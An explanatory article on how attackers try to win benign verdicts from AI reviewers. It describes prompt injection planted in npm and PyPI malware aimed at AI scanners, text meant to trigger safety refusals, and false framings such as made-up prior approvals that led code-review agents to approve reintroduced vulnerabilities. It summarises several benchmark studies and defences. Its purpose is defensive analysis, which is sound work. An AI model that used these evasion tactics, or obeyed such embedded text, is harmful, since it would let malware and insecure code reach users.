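# When Attackers Want an AI System's Approval: Benign Verdicts as Borrowed Trust

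## What it means to seek an AI system's approval

*Two Years, 17K Downloads*, a November 2025 report by the security company Koi, described a malicious package on npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers share code. The package's author had included a sentence that never runs as code, to assure AI scanners that the package was legitimate. Koi did not know whether the sentence had ever fooled a scanner.

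Whoever wrote this package had already made the malware and wanted an AI system to approve it, whereas much of the worry about AI misuse concerns people who want a system to make something for them, such as a virus or a fraudulent email. Companies, marketplaces and journals increasingly use AI systems to judge whether code, emails, advertisements, papers or audit files are acceptable. Other people act on those judgements, often without looking at the item themselves, so a favourable one is valuable to anyone whose item would not survive a closer look.

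### The parties, and the path of a verdict

The *submitter* is whoever controls the item under review, honest or not. The AI reviewer examines the item and gives a *verdict*, a stated judgement such as "approved" or "no issues found". A *benign verdict* is a verdict that the item is harmless or acceptable. The *relying party* acts on the verdict without examining the item. It can be a person deciding whether to install a program, or software, such as a rule that adds code to a product as soon as the reviewer approves it.

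A verdict is produced and used in five steps. At submission, the submitter hands over the item, usually with a description that the submitter also wrote. In the reading step, software around the model gives it all or part of the item and the question to answer. Someone has decided beforehand how much the model sees, whether one file or the whole package, with or without its history. In the judgement step, the model writes an answer, and the surrounding software turns that answer into one of a few categories. Publication attaches the result to the item as a label, a comment or a badge. The result is then a *trust signal*, which is anything a relying party treats as evidence of safety or quality. The last step is reliance, when somebody installs, merges, pays or clicks. No human has to review the item between submission and reliance. On ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to AI agents, OpenClaw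 automatically approves add-ons that an AI analysis finds benign and shows the scan result on their pages.

### Asking for help and asking for approval

When someone asks a model for help with an attack, the output itself is dangerous, so developers can train the model to refuse such requests, and they can filter its outputs. These measures are much less useful when an attacker asks the model to approve something harmful. The output is then a statement such as "the code looks fine", which is also the correct answer to many honest submissions. Whether the statement is wrong depends on what was submitted, so nobody can catch the error by inspecting the answer alone.

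The two requests also differ in how much the attacker has to reveal. Someone who wants a model to write a phishing email has to convey roughly what the email should do, while someone who submits code for review can leave its real purpose unexplained and keep most of the code out of sight. *PRWeaver* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, deals with attackers who spread a malicious feature over several pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each plausible by itself. A reviewer that looks at one of these changes and finds nothing wrong is correct about that change.

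The reviewer's operator sees a routine approval in the log. The relying party suffers the damage, such as a stolen password or a broken server, and may never report it to the operator.

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) observe that most work on language models and code security has examined whether models write, recognise or repair insecure code, while the final decision to approve or reject has received less attention. To test that decision, they gave AI reviewers an ordinary review task whose instructions never mentioned security and looked at whether the reviewers would raise security concerns unprompted. A model that can recognise a vulnerability when asked about vulnerabilities may still fail to stop a change that contains one.

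### Why text inside the item can steer the reviewer

Most of these reviewers are *large language models*, programs that have learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word. A model computes which tokens are likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats. To use one as a reviewer, an operator writes instructions (such as "examine this file and report whether it is dangerous"), software pastes the file in after them, and the model continues the combined text with a verdict.

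The instructions and the file therefore reach the model as one stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains the consequence with a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that line as though the recruiter had written it. This is called *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats the text as an instruction. Security writers call it "indirect" when the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

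The title draws a comparison with an old flaw in websites, where text typed into a form could run as a database command. Engineers fixed that flaw by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that data can never act as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token, and that prompt injection may therefore never go away completely.

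Developers label each part of the text a model processes as coming from the operator, the user, outside material or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside several models to see how well this works. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. The classifiers identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when it was correctly labelled, 83% when all the labels were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. Text written in the style of a user's request also kept registering as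 a request when it was labelled as outside material. The models went largely by how the text sounded, which is a problem for a reviewer because the submitter chooses how the item sounds.

An injected instruction does not always work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and much public reporting establishes only the first. Recorded incidents are also few. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners surveyed for the August 2026 ranking by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, put prompt injection first for the third year running, but a ranking based only on recorded incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard against prompt injection, so that fewer clean cases reach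 a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had rarely succeeded.

*Framing* means describing an item so as to change how a reviewer judges it, without changing the item. A submitter can do this without giving any instruction, for example by calling the removal of a safety check a routine clean-up. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) defines the framing effect as the tendency to let the presentation of information override its content. Framing cannot be forbidden, because honest submitters do it all the time and a reviewer needs some description to understand what it is looking at. Researchers measure its influence by keeping the item fixed and varying only the words around it. The npm package's sentence both gave an instruction and framed the code, by plainly asserting that it was fine.

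### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that receive a benign verdict. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags or rejects. Either rate alone can make a useless reviewer look excellent. *AgentTrap* (2026) ran several scanners over 91 malicious and 50 benign add-ons for AI agents. A language model reading the files flagged 80 of the malicious ones and 2 of the benign ones, which gives a miss rate of about 12% and a false alarm rate of 4%. VirusTotal, a public scanning service, flagged none of the same add-ons when they were uploaded as packages, so its false alarm rate was 0% and its miss rate was 100%.

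Alexopoulos and colleagues document the opposite failure and show how framing affects both rates. They gave models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which programmers had fixed one. They asked a neutral question in one condition, and in another their question asserted that the code was free of the specific kind of vulnerability. The table converts their results for two of the six models into the rates defined above.

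| Model and question | Miss rate | False alarm rate (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, neutral | 2.8% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told the code was free of the flaw | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, neutral | 4.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, told the code was free of the flaw | 11.2% | 71.2% |

The false alarm figures are upper bounds because some flags on repaired files pointed to other, genuine bugs. The researchers checked a sample of 240 of these files' flags by hand and found that 75% were truly false. Even so, GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished vulnerable code from repaired code, flagging nearly every file under the neutral question and passing nearly every file under the reassuring one. It is a small model and now an old one, and the change in wording had far less effect on Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the six. The researchers put the reassurance in the question itself,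 which an outside submitter does not normally control, so the results show how suggestible a model can be but do not estimate how often a real attack gets through.

### What an attacker may want from the reviewer

The submitter's obvious goal is a false "benign" verdict, where the model reads a harmful item and wrongly judges it harmless. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, a report from the security company JFrog, calls this the usual goal of injected text in software packages. The submitter may use injection, framing or just good concealment to get that verdict.

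Cohen's report is mainly about an attack that sought a refusal. A sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages, opened with text written to trigger a model's safety filter, so that the filter would cut off the response before any analysis came out. A refusal helps the attacker only if the surrounding software treats "no answer" as "nothing found", so it matters how that software converts answers into categories. Cohen gave the file to a range of models, and some set-ups refused while others correctly detected the malware. These tests show that the text could block an answer, but not how many working scanners would then have let the file through. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the trick is practical against naive systems that ask a language model first, but conventional detection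 still works. An error or a timeout could serve the same purpose as a refusal if the software treats it the same way.

An attacker can sometimes use a correct verdict. Every verdict has a *scope*, meaning the version the reviewer examined, the question it was asked, the evidence it had and the date of the review. Suppose a reviewer correctly reports that one version of a program contains no known malware, and the publisher then advertises the program as "checked by AI and safe". The advertisement claims much more than the reviewer found. OpenClaw tells its users that a clean scan does not mean an add-on is safe, but such a warning helps only if it stays with the result. It can also be lost without anyone intending it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that AI systems that condensed a claim for later use often kept the claim but dropped the note that nobody had verified it.

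In the remaining kind of case, the AI system may give no verdict. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) reported that scammers on the social network X had got its AI assistant, Grok, to repeat links in its public replies that X does not allow in promoted posts. Grok never said the links were safe. Nati Tal of the security company Guardio, who drew attention to the practice, pointed out that the link then came from an account the system trusted, under a post with a huge audience, which also improved the link's standing with search engines.

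Attackers can also borrow trust from a web address. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* described harmful instructions for Mac users inside shared conversations on the real ChatGPT and Grok websites. People who followed the instructions downloaded a program that steals their data. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* says they weren't suspicious because they already trusted the domains, and notes that another firm was still reporting variants in August.

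### What counts as laundering

*Laundering* means obtaining a benign verdict for a harmful item so that the item gains the reviewer's credibility. When the reviewer judges quality, as with a scientific paper, the item is substandard rather than harmful. The verdict itself is authentic. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) uses "evidence laundering" for a related practice, in which a compromised system puts a valid digital signature on a false record. The signature can help show who produced the record and whether anyone altered it afterwards, but it is not evidence that the record is true.

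The definition requires both a harmful item and a purpose, and many bad verdicts lack one of them. A reviewer that passes a dangerous file has made a miss if nobody was trying to exploit its approval. If a summary loses a caveat by accident, the relying party may suffer just as much, but nobody has laundered anything. An author who describes harmless code in glowing terms is only framing it. A qualified applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is a harder case, because the applicant has used prompt injection and made the verdict unreliable as evidence, even if an honest review would have reached the same conclusion.

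Reviewers sometimes flag harmless work, so OpenClaw gives publishers an address to write to if its scan has flagged them wrongly. Anyone who writes in is openly asking for a benign verdict, including an attacker with a false story. The appeal is honest if the submitter believes the item is harmless and lets the reviewer examine it properly, even if the submitter is mistaken. G DATA's *Testing with live malware* (2026) describes a customer who sent the antivirus company test files from a program that detects the Shai-Hulud worm, saying that G DATA's software had flagged them by mistake. The company's analysts found that the files were real malware that could delete a user's directories if someone inexperienced ran them.

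## Approvals in AI code review

About one pull request in seven involved an AI reviewer by late 2025, according to figures from the company PullFlow cited by Alexopoulos and colleagues. A harmful change that is approved reaches users under the project's own name.

### What the reviewer sees, and who wrote it

A pull request contains a *diff*, which lists the lines added and removed. It also contains prose, including a title, a description, a message for each saved step (a *commit*), comments inside the code, and often a discussion. The submitter writes all of this except other people's remarks in the discussion.

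Code review software gives the model much of the text that accompanies a code change. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that PR-Agent, an open-source review tool, gives the model the pull request's title, branch name and description along with the diff. CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, also includes the commit messages.

Besides the operator's instructions, the model can draw on the project's existing code, the history of earlier changes and sometimes a written security policy. Many reviewers are now agents, meaning that the model can call tools to search the files, read the history and look things up on the web. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe how the project strapi uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When somebody opens a pull request, the agent gets a copy of the project and a list of things to check, and it posts its findings as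 comments.

A diff changes what the program does, so a reviewer can in principle work out its effects or run it. The description that comes with it is never executed, and the submitter can freely write anything there.

### Reversed security fixes

Melo and colleagues measured how much a change's description can help a harmful diff get approved. They started from 150 historical commits that each fixed a publicly disclosed vulnerability, covering ten of the most dangerous classes of software weakness. For each commit, they took the repaired project and proposed a change that reversed the fix, which would bring the vulnerability back. The resulting changes are known to be harmful and contain no model-written code. One diff replaced a safe way of starting another program with one that lets crafted input run as a command, and its description called this routine tidying.

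For each reversed fix, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote titles and descriptions in 15 framings. This produced 2,250 pull requests, in groups of 15 with identical code. The researchers later narrowed these to 1,062 harder cases, and their selection method affects how to interpret the scores.

The reviewing agents worked on a private server. They could read the pull request, browse and search the code, look at commits and earlier reviews, and comment. They could also approve the change, which merged it immediately. They had no tool for running the code, and the researchers had compressed the project's history so that agents could not look up the original fix. Each agent reviewed each case once, using the instructions that did not mention security.

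Melo and colleagues report two scores. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful pull requests that the agent rejected, or 100% minus the miss rate. The *security-reason rate* counts only rejections based on the security problem. A language model read each agent's final explanation and gave credit only if the explanation identified the underlying exploit. The researchers spot-checked its judgements.

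The agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 had the highest refusal rates in every class of weakness, and their rates stayed above roughly 70% under all 15 framings. The other five agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast, had refusal rates about 20 percentage points lower on average.

The security-reason rate varied much more with the type of flaw. For SQL injection, where input text can run as a database command, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 80%. For "use after free", where a program keeps using memory it has already released, they scored only 30% and 20%. Strict scoring accounts for some of this. Agents often wrote, correctly, that removing a check would let the program read outside its memory, but did not explain what an attacker could do with it. That is still reason enough to stop the change, and the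 refusal protects the project as well as one that explains the attack. A refusal over style is worth less, because fixing the style removes the objection.

### Claims the reviewer cannot check

The framings differ in where a reviewer would have to look for evidence. Some are claims about the diff itself, such as that it adds tests or leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Others are claims about the rest of the codebase, such as that another part of the program already performs the check the diff removes. A third group refers to something outside the codebase, such as an earlier approval or a requirement imposed by other software. The rest rely on urgency, jargon or the quantity of text.

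Claims about things outside the pull request worked best. When the description cited an earlier approval or an outside compatibility requirement, refusal rates for the weaker agents fell below 35%. The least effective framing was to describe the change as a security improvement when the diff removed a protection. Even the weaker agents refused more than half of those cases.

GPT-5.4-nano's behaviour suggests a reason. The agent could compare a description with a diff, but how often it did so depended on what the description said. When a description mentioned tests that the diff did not contain, the agent often noticed the mismatch and rejected the change. It approved the same code when the description referred to a made-up earlier decision. It also checked the list of changed files about three times as often when the description itemised many unrelated edits as when the description supplied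 a ready-made security assessment.

GLM-5 did worst when a change's description claimed earlier approval. Where it approved a change with that claim, it had rejected the same code under other framings more than 80% of the time. In one case it objected that a diff removed critical security features "under false pretenses", then approved the identical diff as a correct clean-up when the description cited a previous decision.

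The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent ignored descriptions and rejected four in five changes at random, about 80% of its verdicts under other framings would be rejections, even for code it had approved under one framing. Since each agent saw each case once, some of GLM-5's reversals may be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the refusal rate was lowest under this framing and the agent gave the fictitious decision as its reason for approving. Reviewers also seem fairly consistent when nothing changes. Alexopoulos and colleagues sent 29 rejected changes back to two deployed reviewers ten times each, with no persuasive text, and only 18 of the 290 repeat reviews ended in approval.

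Whether a claim can be checked doesn't explain all the results. With urgent or emotional descriptions, Grok Code Fast's refusal rate fell to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash's stayed at 80%. The researchers' categories are also loose. They group the false claim of a security improvement with the false claim of a bug fix, which was among the most effective framings. The bug-fix claim may have worked better because a diff that removes a protection can look consistent with a bug fix but visibly contradicts a claim of improved security.

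What a reviewer can check also depends on the tools available. None of the agents' ten tools could access the web or the project's issue tracker, where programmers discuss and record decisions. A maintainer or an agent with access to that tracker could quickly find out whether a cited decision existed.

Opus 4.7 also stood out for describing the submission itself as deceptive, for instance as a "fabricated justification" or a known pattern of social engineering. It did this in about a quarter of its transcripts. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1% of cases but refused at a comparable rate, so an agent can evidently refuse a deceptive change without calling it deceptive. GPT-5.5 investigated more, using its tools heavily and rejecting many changes because the description did not match the code. Opus 4.7's accusations are also hard to interpret without knowing how often it would accuse an honest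 contributor.

### How the choice of cases affects the scores

Every pull request in SEVRA-BENCH is harmful. With no honest changes as a control, the false alarm rate of all eight agents is unknown.

Another problem is how the researchers selected cases. They first ran two cheap agents, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, over all 2,250 pull requests and kept only the 1,062 that at least one of the two approved. This saved money and concentrated the test on difficult cases, but the same two agents also appear in the results, and at least one of them had already got each case wrong. If their scores came from those first runs, their two refusal rates could not add up to more than 100%, however good either agent was. Their low positions in the ranking are therefore weak evidence of how well they review code.

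The refusal rates for the other six agents were measured on a set of hard cases, so they probably understate how the agents would do on the full 2,250. Most of the 1,188 discarded cases would presumably have been easy for Opus 4.7 if two small models had both caught them.

The filter also affects the comparison between framings, and may make the advantage of uncheckable claims look smaller than it is. Persuasive framings got many kinds of code past the two cheap agents, including code with fairly obvious flaws, while unpersuasive framings got through mainly when the flaw was hard to see. The flaws left in the unpersuasive cases should therefore be harder to spot on average, yet the other six agents still refused those cases more often.

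*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested 159 known vulnerabilities, chosen without regard to whether weak models had missed them. The researchers submitted each one under five of the SEVRA-BENCH framings, including the three most effective, and counted a success if any of the five attempts won approval. Seven of the 159 got past Claude Sonnet 5 (4.4%) and two got past GPT-5.5 (1.3%).

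GPT-5.5 did much better in the second study than in the first, so a newer model cannot explain the improvement. Reviewers in the second study had instructions to check security, could run the code, and faced a different set of cases. Nobody has yet separated these effects. The low figures also apply only to framing. In the same study, submitters who could alter the code as well as the framing got more changes through.

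As a control, Gong and colleagues gave six reviewer set-ups the genuine repairs for 33 of the vulnerabilities. All 198 reviews ended in approval, so these reviewers were not rejecting everything. But a genuine repair of a known flaw is about the easiest honest change to approve, and some of the models may have seen the repairs in training. A more demanding control would use honest changes that resemble the attacks, such as removing a check that really is redundant or making a change that really follows an earlier decision.

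### High detection and indiscriminate flagging

The framing experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues included repaired files as well as vulnerable ones, and its results show how much a study can miss without that control. The full experiment used 14,910 queries across six models and five wordings, two of which suggested or asserted that the file had a flaw. The earlier table gave results for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.5, and this one gives results for the other four models.

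| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told the code was free of the flaw | Repaired files flagged, told the code was free of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |

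The second column shows that the three models with excellent results in the first column flagged nearly everything. Five of the six models in the study flagged at least 88% of the repaired files under the neutral question, so their high detection rates partly reflect indiscriminate flagging. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged fewer files, but it flagged exactly the same share of both groups.

The researchers read the models' explanations for every correct flag on a vulnerable file. For every model except Opus 4.5, most of these flags named some other problem. Opus 4.5 named the actual vulnerability in 54% of its correct flags, so it found about half the vulnerabilities, not the 95.7% its detection rate suggests. It did better on the repaired files, where more than half of its flags in the hand-checked sample identified other real bugs.

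When reassuring words sharply reduced detection, many of the flags that disappeared had not been responses to the flaw. In all six models, flags fell by more percentage points on repaired files than on vulnerable ones. Sonnet 4.5 was better at telling the two groups apart after the reassurance than before it, but this would not help a project that relied on the model, because its miss rate rose from 2.6% to 24.5%. The milder assurance, which only suggested that the code was secure, lowered Sonnet 4.5's detection rate by less than two percentage points.

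Shahriar and colleagues studied the same problem with eight models and three kinds of context. They told a model who had written the code, how to approach the task or what an error would lead to, and what an earlier check had concluded. The corresponding human tendencies are the halo effect, framing and anchoring. Each kind of context had two wordings, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. The researchers used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions with 435 benign counterparts, plus 970 vulnerable Python and 1,242 vulnerable Java samples.

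Their main measure, the relative gap, is the difference in detection rate between the alarming and reassuring versions, divided by the detection rate under a neutral prompt. If a model caught 60% of the flaws under the neutral prompt, 70% under the alarming version and 50% under the reassuring one, the gap would be 20 points and the relative gap about 33%. Averaged over the models, the relative gap was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect. Of the 144 gaps they tested, 133 were statistically significant.

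These averages ignore direction, so they measure how far the context moved the verdicts, not how much reassurance would help an attacker. GPT 5.2, for example, caught slightly more flaws when the prompt attributed the code to a distinguished security engineer. Framing had the largest effect, but here it was part of the task instructions, which the operator normally writes. A submitter is more likely to have influence over statements about authorship and earlier checks.

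Across all combinations of model and context on the C and C++ set, each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. In a set that was half vulnerable and half benign, only about half the flagged functions were vulnerable, whatever the context. The researchers compare the effect to a volume knob, because the context made a model more or less likely to flag code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from benign code. Models that switched to "vulnerable" under an alarming prompt often described a problem that did not exist.

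The context mattered more for flaws that a reader can find only by following the program's state through several steps. Statements about the author shifted detection of these flaws by 17 points on average, compared with 9 points for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. The surrounding text has more influence on a model's verdict when the code alone does not settle it. Use after free is a flaw that requires following the program's state, and it was also the one that the agents in SEVRA-BENCH explained least often.

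Both studies gave the models isolated files or functions, and Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words. A reviewer that can search the whole project has more ways to check whether a reassuring statement is true.

### Warning the reviewer, or hiding the text

An operator can warn a model about persuasive descriptions. Shahriar and colleagues tested such a warning in a simulated review tool. They first placed reassuring signals in the parts of a submission that the submitter controls. Each model then passed some of the vulnerable functions it had caught without those signals: 97% for LLaMA 3.3, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for GPT 5.2 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Next, the researchers added an instruction that named the suspect fields and warned that the submitter might have written them. The share fell to 6% for Gemini and 9% for GPT 5.2, but only to 69% for LLaMA 3.3, and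 it rose to 25% for Sonnet 4.6. The simulation assumed a project that does not verify authors' identities, so the problem would be weaker in a stricter project. Even so, an operator could not rely on such a warning without testing it on the model in use.

The alternative is to keep the text away from the model altogether. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on two deployed reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, using 33 known vulnerabilities in isolated copies of 20 real projects. They began with a plain version of each harmful change, with a description that only named the changed files. Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 of these changes, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

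Generic assurances about the author or the quality of the code hardly helped the submitter. In 264 tests, they turned one rejection into an approval, and the reviewer rejected that code change in all five repeat reviews. But repeatedly rewriting the descriptions got 32 of the 33 changes past the two reviewers, partly because a submitter who can keep trying needs only one approval.

The researchers then took the versions that had succeeded and hid parts of the text. The table shows how many changes each reviewer still failed to reject, including a few where its verdict was unclear.

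| Text hidden from the reviewer | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and code comments | 1 | 3 |
| Plain version of the change, for comparison | 1 | 3 |

Hiding the description was enough to stop most of the Claude Code cases but few of the CodeRabbit ones, where the commit message or the comments could have the same persuasive effect. With all three hidden, the only changes that still passed were the four that had passed in their plain version. One reintroduced a flaw that affects only a configuration the project advises against. The other three passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit's software, and CodeRabbit consistently rejected them once the researchers simulated a fix.

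This is a strong result for such a simple measure, but hiding the text only returns a reviewer to the verdict it would have given on the code alone, so it cannot reveal a flaw the reviewer would have missed anyway. The changes here reversed published fixes, and both reviewers recognised them as harmful in most cases. The persuasive text had also been prepared for reviewers that could read it. A submitter who knew the reviewer saw only code would have reason to put that effort into the code instead.

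Hiding text also makes honest changes harder to review, an effect the researchers did not measure. The description is often the only place where an author says what a change is for. Without it, a reviewer can still look for dangerous code but cannot tell whether the change does what the author intended, and many ordinary bugs are mismatches of that kind. Comments explain why an odd-looking line is there, so a reviewer that cannot see them may raise more false alarms. Removing context can also hurt detection, as in *PRWeaver*, where three reviewers' detection rates fell by 4 to 11 percentage points when they lost access to the project's history. A project's history is more trustworthy than a stranger's description, so the two cases are not equivalent, but the result is a reason to be cautious about removing everything that is not code.

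A false description can even expose the submitter. Claude Code approved only one plain change. When the researchers attached a description claiming that this change added a protection, Claude Code noticed that the code removed all automatic protection and rejected it. If the operator had hidden the description, the reviewer would not have seen the contradiction.

Reviewing each change twice could keep the benefits of reviewing both with and without its description. The first review would cover only the code. The second would also cover the description, and could add objections but not withdraw any raised in the first. A persuasive description could then no longer remove an objection, but a contradiction between the description and the code would still count against the change. The drawbacks are the extra review and probably more false alarms, since an honest explanation could not remove an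 objection either. Someone would have to check those cases by hand.

### Separating claims from their verification

Melo and colleagues propose that reviewers instead treat the description as a list of claims to check, although they did not test this approach. A reviewer would first extract the pull request's claims, then test each one against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests, the commit history or independent outside evidence. A claim would have no weight until something other than the description supported it.

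A submitter might remove a length check and explain that it is redundant because the input has already been checked elsewhere. That explanation holds only if another check exists, is at least as strict, and covers every route to this code. A reviewer can search for the other check, compare the two conditions, and trace each place that calls the code. If any route bypasses the other check, the removal is unsafe. In many of the SEVRA-BENCH failures, agents identified the removed code, repeated the submitter's explanation that another mechanism gave the same protection, and approved the change without looking for that mechanism.

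The evidence for an approval has to come from a source the submitter does not control. A comment in the diff or a statement that all tests passed is just another claim by the submitter. A test result from the project's own system is better evidence, provided the test exercises the behaviour in question. Tests submitted with the change need their own review, because the submitter chose what they cover.

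The reviewer won't be able to verify every claim. If a description cites a decision by the maintainers, the reviewer can look for it in the project's records or ask the person named. If it can do neither, it should treat the claim as unsupported and judge the diff as if the claim weren't there. Its comment can name the unverified claim so that a maintainer who knows whether the decision was made can resolve it before anyone merges the code.

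## Malware scanners and text written for an AI reader

Since at least January 2025, some malware authors have written text addressed to the scanners that check their software packages. Pull request authors are supposed to explain their changes to reviewers, but package authors have no comparable reason to address a scanner.

### How language models came to read packages

Anyone can publish a package on npm, and an attacker who steals a developer's account can add malware to a package that people already trust. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub published 7,197 malware advisories in 2025, 69% more than the year before, and that the Shai-Hulud worm accounted for most of them.

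Older scanners compare code with rules that describe known malware. Attackers evade these rules by *obfuscating* their code, which means making it hard to read without changing what it does. A rule against all obfuscation would also flag legitimate packages, because some companies obfuscate their code to stop others copying it. A language model can often work out what an obfuscated file does and explain it in plain English. Cohen points out that fixed rules are bad at this.

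Security companies use models alongside older methods, often as the last step. One of the scanners that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested prompts the model to rate how malicious a file is from 0 to 1, and they used 0.5 as the threshold between benign and malicious.

The package text that a model receives usually includes comments, which programmers write to explain code to each other. Special characters mark the start and end of each comment, and the software that runs the program skips the text between them. The model can identify comments by the same characters, but their words can still affect its verdict, like any other text it receives. Text that the program stores but never uses can have the same effect. An attacker can add either with almost no effort, because the extra words do not change how the malware runs.

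In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traces the practice to a short Windows script from January 2025 that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. Its opening comment told AI systems that they need not analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers, though the script contained no code to do so. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos, a security research group, found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. Attackers who copy a comment exactly have probably not tested it, and may add it simply because doing so takes little effort.

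By July 2026 the team had collected 84 samples from four malware families that contained text meant to influence AI analysis. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

### A package that stayed on npm for almost two years

The npm package that Koi reported in late 2025, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, imitated the name and documentation of a popular tool that checks code for mistakes, but it had none of that tool's functions. When installed, it collected the computer's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. The sentence for AI readers, which also included an instruction to forget what they knew, was stored as text that the rest of the code never used.

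Koi trains its AI-based scanner to look for attempts at manipulation, and the scanner flagged the package because of this sentence. This is the only scanner result on record.

The package had lasted so long for more ordinary reasons. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but npm did not remove it. The author kept publishing new versions with the same behaviour, up to 1.2.1. Vulnerability databases listed only version 1.1.6, so developers who installed a later one got no warning. The Hacker News reported 18,988 downloads, but that figure is not evidence that the sentence worked, because Koi found the sentence in version 1.2.1 and many of the downloads may have been of earlier versions.

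### Thousands of lines of reassurance

Cloudflare (2026) describes a much longer message. The company runs a network that delivers websites and lets customers upload and run small programs called Workers. In March 2026, its threat research team noticed a surge of Workers that relayed internet traffic through the network as proxies. One contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, which described the code as a legitimate private project that performed only routine operations.

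The researchers flagged this script during routine analysis. Cloudflare gives no instance of its live system passing a script because of such notices.

### Text that may be meant to stop the analysis

On 8 June 2026, attackers published infected versions of Python packages as part of Hades, a branch of the Shai-Hulud campaign. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* counts 37 infected files across 19 packages on PyPI, Python's counterpart to npm. It is unclear who was responsible, because the worm's authors had released its source code in May and anyone could have adapted it. The main malicious file, which steals passwords and access keys, began with a long block of text addressed to AI systems.

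Researchers disagree about the purpose of that text. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes fake system instructions combined with material that AI safety policies forbid, which could make a model refuse, become confused or reach a verdict too early. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, states that the text is meant to trigger refusals. StepSecurity, another security company, describes an instruction to ignore the code below and report the package as clean.

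Both readings could be right if the fake instructions asked for a clean verdict and the forbidden material was there to provoke a refusal. The campaign may also have used more than one version of the text, since the sample Cohen examined never asked for a clean verdict.

None of these companies names a scanner that cleared a Hades package. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of their publication. One warning sign was that the attackers had uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool, which text inside the file could not hide.

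Cohen's tests show how a scanner could still fail. Cohen tried Claude through the chatbot, the programming interface and a coding agent, and all three blocked the response. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked the answer when Cohen used the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read to the end and reported both the injected text and the disguised code. In the blocked cases, the model visibly listed suspicious features before a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal. A better model would not have fixed this, because the analysis was already going well when the filter discarded it.

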